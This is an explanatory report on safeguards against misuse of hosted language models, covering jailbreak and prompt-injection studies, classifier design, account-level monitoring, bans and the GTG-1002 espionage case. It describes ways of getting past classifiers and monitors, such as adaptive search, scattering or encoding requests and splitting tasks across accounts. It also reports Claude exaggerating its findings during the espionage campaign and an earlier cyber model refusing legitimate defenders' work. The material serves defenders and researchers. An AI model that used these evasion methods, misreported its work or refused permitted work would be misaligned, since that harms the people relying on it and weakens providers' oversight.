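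On the second system, an attacker who works out what the 40 successful requests have in common can reuse it. If they share a phrasing, she may be able to rephrase the other 960 the same way and get answers to most of those too. If they share only a subject that the developer forgot to cover, she can reliably get help with that subject but no others. Either way, she no longer needs hundreds of failed attempts.

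Testers can distinguish the two systems by sending each request several times. They also need to vary the requests that succeed to see whether the weakness extends to other subjects. Without these checks, a published average of 4% could describe either system.

Jones and colleagues also used a small test to forecast the worst case among a much larger number of requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast risks among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. But they drew both sets of requests from the same source and assumed that attackers would not adapt. The method suits a provider that wants to know what many users will find by chance, but it cannot predict a new technique that an expert develops later.

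### Static and adaptive attacks

A **static attack** is one that testers choose in advance and run unchanged against every system. An **adaptive attack** is one that the attacker revises in response to how the particular system behaves. Static attacks take little effort to run and repeat, and they reasonably imitate a novice who copies prompts from the internet. But a developer may have trained its safeguard on the same or similar attacks, and a good result is then weak evidence that the safeguard will stop new ones.

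In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) measured how much adapting attacks to a defence changes their success rate. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, including 2% for MetaSecAlign. The team's own static tests of Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching gave rates as low as 1%.

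Only two of the defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks. The other ten are meant to stop prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that a model reads on another person's behalf, such as an email. The attack methods are similar, but the victim of a prompt injection is usually the user.

Most of the automated attacks used a language model to improve the attack's wording by trial and error, as in the experiments by Panfilov and colleagues. In one version, the researchers also trained this model during the attack, rewarding it for progress. They chose the method they thought most likely to work against each defence and checked the successes by hand.

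| Type of defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: over 95%; RPO: 98% |
| Further training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers: 100%; StruQ: 100%; MetaSecAlign: 96% |
| Separate detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor: 90% or more; PIGuard: 71% |
| Checks that rely on information hidden from the attacker | Data Sentinel: success in every case; MELON: 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |

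The attack on Data Sentinel shows how an attacker can raise *p*. The system rejected every attempt at first. About halfway through, the attacking model found a few attempts that partly worked and quickly refined them into one that succeeded.

The standard static attack in one prompt-injection benchmark never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defence. An adaptive search succeeded against the same undefended model in 75% of cases. A defence that did nothing would therefore have received a perfect score if tested on GPT-5 Mini with the static attack.

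The team also ran a prompt injection competition with more than 500 contestants and $20,000 in prizes. The contestants could see the model's reasoning and actions, but did not know which defences they faced. They beat all 40 challenges. On the 29 scenarios that the automated search also attempted, at least one contestant succeeded every time, while the search succeeded on 69% with up to 800 tries per scenario.

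The perfect score is for all participants combined. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search. Most individual submissions failed, and one defence, MELON, made success much rarer with some models. In one challenge against a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. Other defences had little effect, and in several challenges people succeeded more often with a defence than without one.

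These results are strong evidence against the original claims of near-perfect protection, but weaker evidence of what a customer of a hosted model could do. The automated attacks on the two jailbreak defences used the probabilities that the model assigned to particular words, which a provider does not have to reveal. The automated attacks on the detectors were given the detector's confidence score. Nasr and colleagues also allowed large computing budgets, because they wanted to know whether the defences could fail, not how much computation that would take.

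### Whether imperfect safeguards are useless

Safeguards are worth paying for even if a skilled attacker will get through, because most attackers are not skilled. Nasr and colleagues recommend keeping detectors as one part of a defence, since detectors block some unsophisticated and opportunistic attacks.

A safeguard can still make an attack harder for experts. In tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard reduced the success rate of the adaptive search from 100% to 71%. Where the search still succeeded, the median number of tries before the first success rose from 13 to 46. A program can easily make 46 tries, so the extra work alone would deter few people, but the extra failures would give a provider more chances to notice the attacker. PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the system completed from 74% to 39%, a loss few providers could accept.

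Stronger safeguards can make a model take much longer to jailbreak. Davies compares two models released six months apart. His team needed about ten minutes to jailbreak the first, using an attack that was already public, and more than seven hours to jailbreak the second. Seven hours would not stop a determined professional, but it would probably deter someone with only a passing interest in doing harm. Davies also warns that his team has developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders have improved, so a provider has to keep investing to preserve the advantage.

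The effort needed to find a bypass protects a hosted model less when an attacker can search for one where the provider can't observe the attempts. An attacker might develop a technique on an open-weight model with similar safeguards and use it on the hosted model only once it is reliable. If the technique works there too, the attacker has still spent time and computing on the search, but the provider sees few of the failures.

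## Building safeguards that act on each request

A provider can make attackers search longer for a way past its safeguards by combining the model's own refusals with classifiers that check requests and answers. Each layer stops different attackers and has its own drawbacks.

### The layers in order

Refusal training is the first safeguard because developers apply it while making the model. It works well against people who ask plainly. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol received requests for advanced hacking help, such as getting around a login check. The model completed 1.5% of them with every safeguard in place and 2.0% after OpenAI removed the separate filters that screen requests about computer security. The model therefore refused nearly all of the requests without help from those filters. However, the examples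 OpenAI published are direct requests, like those a non-expert would send.

Refusals hold up much less well against jailbreaks. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tried 5,681 jailbreaks on a version of Claude that relied on refusal training, and 86% succeeded. The team, mostly from Anthropic, had discarded attempts that failed on a model with no safeguards, so 86% is the share of workable attacks that got through. In earlier experiments, they had trained a model on successful attacks, but the improvement did not carry over reliably between formats, such as from ordinary text to code.

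Refusals need no extra computation when a request arrives. But they are part of the model's weights, so the provider cannot simply switch them off for one customer. When OpenAI wanted to refuse fewer requests from trusted security researchers, it trained a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which completed 95% of the same test requests.

An input classifier can recognise many published jailbreaks, including ones that would work on the model itself, so it is most useful against a non-expert who copies prompts. Sharma and colleagues tested safeguards on a random sample of prompts written by paid attackers. Only about 16% of the prompts obtained substantial harmful detail from a model with no safeguards, probably because many attackers had changed their questions so much that the answers were no longer relevant. Refusal training reduced the rate to 14%, and an input classifier reduced it to 2%.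 These rates are averages over all the attempts, so they do not measure how well the best attack works. An expert can scatter a harmful request through harmless text and have the model reassemble it.

An input classifier takes a lot of compute mainly because it has to process so much text. In a sample of Claude.ai traffic, inputs averaged about 19,300 tokens and answers about 600.

Adding an output classifier reduced the success rate on the same prompts from 2% to 0.5%. The classifier will often stop a non-expert whose jailbreak gets past the earlier layers, because the answer he wants has to contain the harmful information in a form he can read. An expert may be able to evade it by making the model answer in coded language.

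An output classifier also has to act before the harmful part reaches the user. In a test on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, Sharma and colleagues found that the classifier stopped 117 too late. The software around the classifier can also fail. During Anthropic's first reward programme, an error let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. The classifier may also cut off useful answers to honest customers partway through.

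When a classifier blocks a request, the provider can refuse it outright or send it to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Fable 5 passes blocked biology requests to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. If the classifier blocks a student's question by mistake, she still gets an answer, and probably a good one. Because rerouting reduces the harm from false positives, the provider can block more requests. A rerouted request gives non-expert and expert attackers nothing they couldn't have gotten by asking the weaker model directly. The expert does learn that a classifier intervened, because Anthropic tells users when it blocks a request. Rerouting works least well for professionals who need the stronger model for work in the blocked subject.

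McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, defeated layered safeguards in tests where the attacker could tell which layer had blocked a request.

### Training a classifier from written rules

A provider can make a classifier by instructing an ordinary language model to look for harmful requests. Sharma and colleagues found that a smaller model trained for the task caught more jailbreaks and cost less to run. They call their method Constitutional Classifiers because it starts with a constitution, a written list of permitted and prohibited content.

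The published example concerns chemical weapons. The prohibited part includes obtaining and purifying restricted chemicals. The permitted part includes school chemistry and the properties of household products. The permitted part also includes harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as counterfeiting money, because the researchers wanted this classifier to detect only one kind of harm. Some permitted entries share wording with prohibited ones, such as an entry about improving your concentration at work, which is presumably there so that the classifier does not learn to flag the word "concentration".

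A language model without refusal training then writes requests for the entries on both lists, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals. To teach the classifier to recognise disguised requests, the researchers translate and paraphrase the examples and wrap them in known jailbreaks. They also add ordinary harmless text, which they collect from contractors instead of customers' conversations.

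An early version of the safeguard used additional attacks that a model invented from descriptions of known techniques. The improved version omitted them because the supposedly harmless examples were too close to the prohibited subjects, which made the labels unreliable.

The next step is to fine-tune a small model on all these examples. The researchers started from a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had no refusal training, because a model that already refuses may treat every mention of explosives as harmful, even when the rules prohibit only certain kinds. The input classifier learns to label a whole request as harmful or harmless.

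The output classifier has a harder task because it must score an unfinished answer. After each token *t* it produces a score *s*ₜ between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. During training, the researchers compare the correct label with

*p*ₜ = (1 − ω) × *s*ₜ + ω × max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₜ).

The weight ω starts at 0, so only the current score counts and the classifier learns from every token, which keeps early training stable. The weight then rises steadily to 1 by three-quarters of the way through training, after which only the highest score so far counts. This matches how the system works in use, where a single score above the threshold ends the answer.

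Finally, the researchers tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding fixed limits on false positives. On one public collection of long conversations, for example, the classifiers could raise the false positive rate by at most half a percentage point. To cover a new danger, a provider can write a new constitution and repeat the process.

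The finished system refused more than 95% of the 5,681 jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for refusal training alone. The attempts used techniques absent from the training examples, but they were static attacks and concerned only ten questions. The researchers also chose the thresholds using their collection of jailbreak attempts, which may have improved the result slightly.

On 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. An earlier prototype, which Anthropic had invited paid attackers to test, refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Much of the improvement came from a longer list of permitted subjects. Including examples from this list in the training data also improved attack detection by more than 40% at the same false positive limit.

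The classifiers were much less accurate on difficult science. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general academic exam, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, so the researchers attribute the problem to the classifiers' limited knowledge of chemistry.

### Checking the request and answer together

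*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses of this design. An attacker can scatter a harmful request through harmless material so that the input classifier misses it. An attacker can also have the model answer in a code that makes sense only alongside the request, which the output classifier does not receive.

Such tricks often make the model less competent. Two attacks that combined scattered requests with disguised answers cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of GPQA questions from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other. Cunningham and colleagues are still concerned, because the difference between the two scores suggests that attackers could find a technique that reduces the model's competence less.

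The researchers made three changes. The first was an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. It used 50% more compute than the original pair of classifiers because a larger model checked every answer.

The second change was to use two stages. A small classifier screens all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a larger one, which makes the final decision. The small classifier can produce many false positives, since each one uses some extra computing but does not lead to a refusal. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this reduced the computing required by a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier.

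The third was to replace the small classifier with a linear probe. A language model computes many internal numbers, called activations, for every token it processes. The probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results to score how harmful the exchange appears. Since the main model has already computed the activations, the probe adds very little computation. For a model the size of Google's Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe uses about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

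Training the probe is difficult because the examples have one label for the whole exchange. Two conversations may begin with the same harmless paragraph, after which only one turns to weapons. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate for the shared paragraph. To avoid this, the researchers average the score over 16 tokens and give each position *t* the weight

*w*ₜ = exp(*z*ₜ) / Σ exp(*z*ᵤ),

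where *z*ₜ is the averaged score and the sum runs over every scored position *u* in the exchange. A position with a score of 3 counts about 148 times as much as one with a score of −2. The probe therefore learns mostly from the passages it already scores as harmful, and a harmless opening has little effect. The weighting also penalises a confident mistake in a harmless conversation heavily, which is useful because one such mistake would block the rest of the answer.

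In the final system, the probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then decides on that traffic using both scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. The combination works better than either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

The table compares the four systems. A serious bypass is an attack that obtained answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

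| System | Computing cost, original = 100 | Serious bypasses found by paid attackers | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

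The clearest improvement is that the final system uses less computing. Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 system.

The evidence that the final system is harder to bypass is weaker, because the counts are so small. If bypasses occur independently, the chance of finding at most one in 198,000 queries would be about 48% for a system no better than the exchange classifier, and about 12% for one no better than the original design. The attackers' questions and rewards also changed between some tests. Experts working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, although this took considerable effort and automated tools.

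Anthropic also claims that refusals of harmless requests fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from a system with a different constitution. In Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison, the original design refused 0.073% of requests, which makes the drop about a third. Both intermediate systems refused fewer requests than the final one.

### Why most flags are false

When harmful requests are rare, even a very accurate classifier flags more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose a hosted model receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and flags 0.1% of the others. It then flags 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct.

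A better detection rate would barely change this, because it could catch only five more harmful requests. A false positive rate of 0.05%, the refusal rate of Anthropic's final system, would still produce 5,000 false flags a day. For half the flags to be correct, the classifier could flag only about one harmless request in 105,000.

A provider therefore can't reasonably close an account because of one flag, but it can take a milder step, such as rerouting the request or checking it again. If a probe passed 5.5% of these 10 million requests to a second classifier, that classifier would receive 550,000 a day and clear nearly all of them.

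The average rate also doesn't show which users get the false flags. Suppose 0.3% of the 10 million daily requests were difficult chemistry questions, and the classifier flagged 26% of them, as Sharma and colleagues found on GPQA. Those 30,000 questions would produce 7,800 false flags a day. Most customers would never notice the classifier, but it would flag some chemists several times a week.

### The safety margin

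The safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that a provider blocks on purpose, also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Suppose a classifier scores requests for danger from 0 to 100, and the provider wants to stop everything above 70 but sets the blocking threshold at 40. The margin is then the range from 40 to 70. A disguise that lowers any score by 20 points would let a request that scores 55 pass at 35, but a dangerous request that scores 90 would fall only to 70 and still be blocked. Anthropic says the technique that led to Fable 5's suspension got only requests in the margin past the safeguards. A stronger disguise could get more dangerous requests through, and a universal jailbreak would do so across the whole range.

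The margin for biology was initially so wide that the classifier blocked almost every biology question when Fable 5 launched. Anthropic judged that this was better than delaying the model for weeks or months, since people could use it for other subjects in the meantime. It then rewrote the biology constitution with advice from outside experts, described the harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. In August 2026 the company reported that these changes had reduced the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. It also says it verified that the new classifier still generally blocks harmful requests, but it gives no figure for how many the classifier misses.

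### Disputed boundaries

A wider margin helps when a classifier is unsure what a request means, but in some fields the meaning is clear and the difficulty is that legitimate and malicious users need the same help. Scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. Anthropic also cites captopril, a blood pressure drug that researchers developed by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure collapse. A person planning harm can describe this kind of work in the same terms.

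Computer security has even more of this overlap. Anthropic sorts requests to Fable 5 into four groups by how useful each activity is to attackers compared with defenders. Even the prohibited group includes work that defenders do regularly, such as testing whether an intruder could avoid detection. Anthropic blocks these requests because attackers use such techniques often and the potential harm is high.

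High-risk dual use is the most disputed group, because it includes the daily work of penetration testers. Breaking into a company's network may be a crime or a service the company has paid for, depending on who does it and with what permission. The request is not reliable evidence of either, since anyone can claim to have permission.

The boundary between high-risk and low-risk use also depends on which vulnerabilities other companies' models can already find, so the same request could change category when a competitor releases a better model. Anthropic argues that finding and responsibly reporting vulnerabilities helps defenders more than attackers, although it acknowledges attackers can build exploits from published reports. It therefore blocks automatically creating exploits even where it allows searching for vulnerabilities.

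Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates across leading models. Anthropic has since loosened its rules to let customers use its newer model to find vulnerabilities, though still not to develop exploits. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the newer model's cyber safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives, partly because of this change. That part of the reduction does not show that the classifier has become more accurate.

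### Verified access

If an attacker and a defender send the same request, a classifier has to block both or allow both. The provider can tell them apart only if it knows something about the customer. Suppose one in 50 people who ask a public model for a working exploit intends harm, compared with one in 5,000 among customers the provider has vetted. If the provider answered one such request from each of 10,000 people in each group, it would help about 200 attackers in the public group and two in the vetted group.

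Anthropic applies this idea by offering the same underlying model in two forms. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and is available to the public. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic released it only to a few trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. The public version can have a wide safety margin without depriving those partners of the model's most useful abilities. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program also gives verified professionals access to Claude models with looser biology safeguards.

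OpenAI's equivalent for computer security is Daybreak, which CyberScoop describes as more open than Anthropic's arrangement for Mythos, though still restricted. Since August 2026 it has had two levels of access. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol for approved defenders, who use it for work such as reviewing code and responding to incidents. The model itself still refuses most advanced requests, so Blue raised completion only from 1.5% to 2.0% in OpenAI's test. Daybreak Red provides GPT-5.6-Cyber for authorised security testing and research into exploits. This model completed 95% of the test requests, up from 57% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, whose persistent refusals drew complaints from researchers. The test measures willingness to answer, not whether the answers work.

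Verification excludes some of the people it should help. An independent researcher may lack the documents that a large company can produce, and a small firm dealing with a break-in has no time to apply. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes how OpenAI is trying to reach more defenders indirectly, by expanding its partner programme, which builds the models into security companies' products and services.

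Vetting also makes approved accounts more valuable to thieves. So besides checking identities, OpenAI monitors these accounts, restricts what customers may use them for and requires legal declarations. Since September 2026, it has also required individual Daybreak customers to use hardware security keys, small devices that make a stolen password much less useful.

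## Detecting attackers across many requests

A classifier that evaluates each request separately applies the same scrutiny to an attacker's two-hundredth attempt as to the first. If it blocks 199 attempts and misses one, the attacker has succeeded, and the blocks have only delayed him. A provider that counts each account's blocked attempts can close his account well before he succeeds.

Developing a jailbreak is largely trial and error, so attackers make many attempts that get blocked. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which a program sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt to find one that works. An honest customer might send one such prompt by wording a question badly, but is unlikely to send hundreds.

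Some attackers avoid blocks with a **decomposition attack**, in which they split a harmful task into parts that look harmless, get an answer to each part and combine the answers elsewhere. A reader who wants the answer to 7 across from the newspaper's crossword model might ask for seven-letter rivers in one conversation and for rivers that flow through Germany in another. A more accurate classifier would not help, because neither request is harmful on its own and other readers ask the same things for ordinary reasons.

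### From logs to bans

To detect either pattern, a provider has to log each request and answer, the account and time, and any classifier scores.

The provider scores accounts as well as requests. Suppose a classifier flags 0.1% of an honest customer's requests and 20% of an attacker's, and the provider examines any account with at least five flags in its last 50 requests. This rule would catch about 98% of attackers. If false flags were independent, an honest customer would have about a two in a billion chance of being examined.

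False flags cluster on certain legitimate users, such as chemists who ask difficult questions, and these users could be flagged as often as an attacker. An account's score therefore has to reflect more than the number of flags, such as how dangerous the subject was and whether the customer kept rewording a refused request.

The next step is to link accounts that may belong to the same person, using shared payment details, shared network addresses, or similar requests sent at similar times. Missing a link lets a banned attacker return with a clean record, but linking accounts too freely may combine the harmless questions of two students in the same dormitory into one suspicious history.

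Software can do all this for millions of accounts, but a person should check the highest-scoring ones before the provider takes drastic action. A reviewer may see at once that the chemist is preparing a lecture. For doubtful accounts, the provider can take steps that are easy to reverse: limiting the number of requests, asking for proof of identity or withdrawing its strongest model. It can ban accounts that clearly belong to attackers. Delaying a ban may help the provider find an attacker's other accounts, but it also lets the attacker keep using the model.

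### The arithmetic of bans

Suppose each flagged request has a 2% chance of leading to a ban, and an attacker has to send 200 flagged requests to develop a jailbreak. The chance that one account avoids a ban through all 200 is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8%.

If the attacker loses all his progress at each ban, he has to keep opening accounts until one lasts for all 200 requests. That takes 1 / 0.0176, or about 57 accounts on average, and about 2,800 flagged requests in total. If he keeps what he has learned, he needs only 200 flagged requests across all his accounts. These lead to about four bans, so he needs about five accounts.

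| Chance of a ban per flagged request | Flagged requests needed | Chance that one account survives | Average accounts if progress is lost | Average accounts if progress is kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 1.8% | 57 | 5 |
| 5% | 200 | 0.004% | About 28,500 | 11 |
| 2% | 20 | 67% | 1.5 | 1.4 |

Most attackers will need closer to five accounts than 57, because they keep their notes after a ban. Raising the chance of a ban to 5% makes the task hopeless for an attacker who starts over each time, but one who keeps their progress needs only six more accounts. The provider can undo some of that progress by studying each closed account and training its classifiers on the technique it finds.

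The last row could describe an expert who does most of the work on an open-weight model and needs to make only 20 flagged requests to the hosted one. He has a two in three chance of finishing before his first ban. A novice who copies a working jailbreak may not trigger any flags until the provider learns to recognise that jailbreak.

Bans do little against a learning attacker unless new accounts are hard to get, because he needs so few of them. If opening an account takes only an email address, five accounts cost almost nothing. If each account requires a different verified identity, and stolen identities cost $300 each, he has to spend about $1,500. If he can't get a second identity, his chance of success falls back to 1.8%. An identity check helps most when the provider bans the person, so that he can't verify himself again under a new email address.

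A provider could not give every flag a fixed 2% chance of triggering a ban, because a chemist with three false flags a week would have about a 96% chance of losing her account within a year. If the chance of a ban instead rises with the account's score, honest customers are safer, but the first few flags on any account carry little risk. An attacker could then abandon each account before its score gets high, so it becomes more important for the provider to link his accounts.

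### A benchmark for split tasks

A decomposition attack may produce no flags to count. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such attacks work and whether they can be detected. The hypothetical attacker has moderate domain expertise and access to two models: a capable hosted model that refuses harmful requests, and a model without safeguards that runs on his own computer but is too weak to do the harmful task. The weak model splits the task, sends the parts to the hosted model and assembles the answers. The defender can examine everything a user has sent, and wins by flagging the user before he completes the task.

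Existing test questions did not suit this experiment. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, could do more than 90% of the tasks in HarmBench, so an attacker would not need a hosted model for them. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7 answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a public test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and computer attacks, so an attacker could ask those questions directly.

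The researchers therefore built two datasets, one on biology and one on computer security. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions to make them harder and more harmful. They kept a question only if several capable models without refusals agreed on the answer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused it, and weaker models got it wrong in at least four of five runs. Only 50 of 4,800 candidate biology questions passed. The team has not released the full set, because the questions could be dangerous.

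The researchers' decomposition attack got 69% of the biology questions right using OpenAI's o3, with 12 requests to the hosted model per question. The best jailbreak they tried got 57%. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two methods were about equal, at 46% and 47%. The questions were multiple choice, so some correct answers were guesses, and choosing the right option is much easier than doing the laboratory work.

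Splitting a task helped attackers mainly by making it harder for detectors to recognise. Brown and colleagues measured this with AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random harmful example as more suspicious than a random harmless one. Guessing would score 0.5. Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta, scored 0.71 on jailbreak prompts but only 0.60 on the parts of split tasks. After further training on examples of these attacks, it scored 0.89 and 0.76 respectively.

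The researchers stored each user's requests with the highest suspicion scores and gave them to a language model along with the latest request. This raised the detection score on split tasks from 0.76 to 0.79 for the retrained Llama Guard, and from 0.71 to 0.86 for the larger Llama 3 70B, which was better at finding a pattern in the evidence.

All the detectors still performed poorly when the attacker hid his requests among many harmless ones. As harmful requests became rarer, a larger share of the flags were false, and a provider could catch the attacker only by also flagging many honest users. The test was harder than a provider's real job because the harmless examples also came from WMDP and concerned the same dangerous subjects, but easier because the defender knew which requests came from the same person.

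### Comparing requests across accounts

An attacker with several accounts can split a task among them so that no single history contains all of it. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built an attack of this kind and a monitor to detect it. An open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, planned how to solve hacking exercises and gave pieces of the work, described as routine engineering, to separate copies of GPT-5.2. It solved between 37% and 40% of the difficult exercises with these helpers, and none on its own. An ordinary monitor that examined one conversation at a time caught only about a fifth of these attacks at a modest false positive rate, though it caught nearly all attacks that split the task within a single conversation.

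The new monitor first scores how suspicious each request is. It then converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and uses it to group the request with related ones from any account. If the highest suspicion scores in a group add up to more than a threshold, a language model reads the most suspicious examples together and decides whether to refuse the current request. Several mildly suspicious requests can therefore trigger a review even if none would alone. The monitor adds almost no delay for about 99% of traffic.

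The researchers hid attacks in simulated traffic with 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. When both monitors interrupted 1.47% of the harmless conversations, the new monitor caught 66% of the campaigns and the ordinary monitor caught 55%. A campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its requests, even if the attacker could have carried on.

Harmful conversations are much rarer on a large service than in this test, so nearly all of the monitor's flags there would be false, as with classifiers that check single requests. A provider should therefore use the flags only to select accounts for closer examination.

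Six people then attacked successive versions of the monitor over two months, with full knowledge of how it worked. They found that renaming files or changing vocabulary could scatter related requests across different groups, so the researchers made the monitor check several neighbouring groups. The exercise also showed that the monitor could catch ordinary jailbreaks, because people reused variations of the same technique after switching accounts. This reuse partly offsets the advantage of an attacker who keeps what he learned after a ban, since his new account may resemble those the provider has already closed.

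*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao et al., 2026) shows why no such monitor can solve the whole problem. Suppose three accounts each ask for one harmless piece of code. They may belong to three strangers, or to one person who will combine the pieces on their own computer. If nothing connects the accounts, the provider's records are the same in both cases, so the provider has to treat the strangers and the attacker alike, however it analyzes them.

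Sun and colleagues collected 91 programming tasks that models refuse when asked for the whole task at once. The tasks required 365 pieces of functionality, and the team gathered 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces. The test limited defences to blocking at most 1% of those requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. On kinds of task not used in developing the defences, every defence within these limits let at least 99% of attacks succeed on the first attempt and all of them by the second.

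One of the ten defences, an adaptation of the grouping monitor, blocked almost nothing within the limits. Another was given perfect information about what each request contributed to a harmful task. On the main set of tasks, it could stop every attack only by also blocking 22% of the harmless requests for the same pieces.

These results are much worse than those from the grouping monitor's own tests, mainly because the traffic was different. In the earlier tests, most harmless conversations were about general programming and web browsing, so related pieces of an attack stood out. Sun and colleagues surrounded each piece with honest requests for the same thing. With the fewest honest requests they tested, one defence within the limits held attackers to 40% success on the first attempt, though this rose to 84% by the fifth. Neither team used real attacks hidden in a provider's real traffic,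 so it is unclear which result is closer to what a provider would see. It probably depends on the task, since many people need code that copies files but few need help with a rare pathogen.

Sun and colleagues conclude that providers must either make new identities hard to obtain or gather evidence beyond the requests, such as reliable links between identities. The calculation about bans supports the same conclusion.

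### The GTG-1002 campaign

Attackers have already split real operations this way. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002.

The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The group's software divided each intrusion into small technical tasks, such as testing whether a stolen password worked, and sent them to separate copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the attackers claimed to work for security firms doing defensive tests. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved major steps.

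These disguises worked for a while on individual requests. At the campaign's peak, the group made thousands of requests, at several per second. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and says the sustained activity led to the detection, though it does not describe the signals in detail. It then investigated for ten days and banned accounts as it identified them, so the group may have kept using some accounts for days after the first detection.

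Anthropic does not say when the group started, so outsiders cannot tell how long it operated before anyone noticed. The company confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, so the monitoring came too late for some victims. It says it has since improved its cyber classifiers and is working on earlier detection of automated attacks and better ways to investigate operations spread across many accounts.

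Security specialists questioned the account. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, points out that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as the attackers' tools or network addresses that other organisations can use to check whether the same group has attacked them. He also reports that many people in the industry found AI's role unclear, and he doubts that Claude worked as reliably as the report suggests. Only a few of the 30 intrusions succeeded, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have passwords that did not work.

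Others questioned the company's motives. The Stack reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour established companies.

These criticisms mostly concern how much Claude achieved and why Anthropic publicised the case. They cast less doubt on the claim that the group evaded checks on individual requests by dividing its work, but that claim also depends on Anthropic's account. The case can't show how often monitoring works, because providers can't report campaigns they don't notice.

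### Customers who forbid logs

A provider can't compare requests it has not kept, and some customers' contracts forbid it to keep them. Under zero data retention, the provider does not store prompts or answers once it has processed a request. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, this keeps the customer's content out of OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs. Classifiers can still check each request as it arrives, but the provider cannot go back to the text later to look for a pattern.

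Anthropic restricted these arrangements when it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. From 9 June 2026, it required prompts and answers for both models to be kept for 30 days, even when customers used the models through another company's cloud service. This did not affect consumer accounts, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned businesses that the rule overrode zero-retention agreements they had already negotiated and that they could not opt out. In response to the privacy concern, Anthropic blocks all its employees from reading the retained conversations by default. If its automated systems flag a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires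 keeping it.

These limits were not enough for some customers, because a promise that reviewers will rarely look does not remove the customers' own obligations. A law firm may have to control exactly who sees a client's documents, and a company that adds a supplier with access to sensitive data may have to notify all its own customers.

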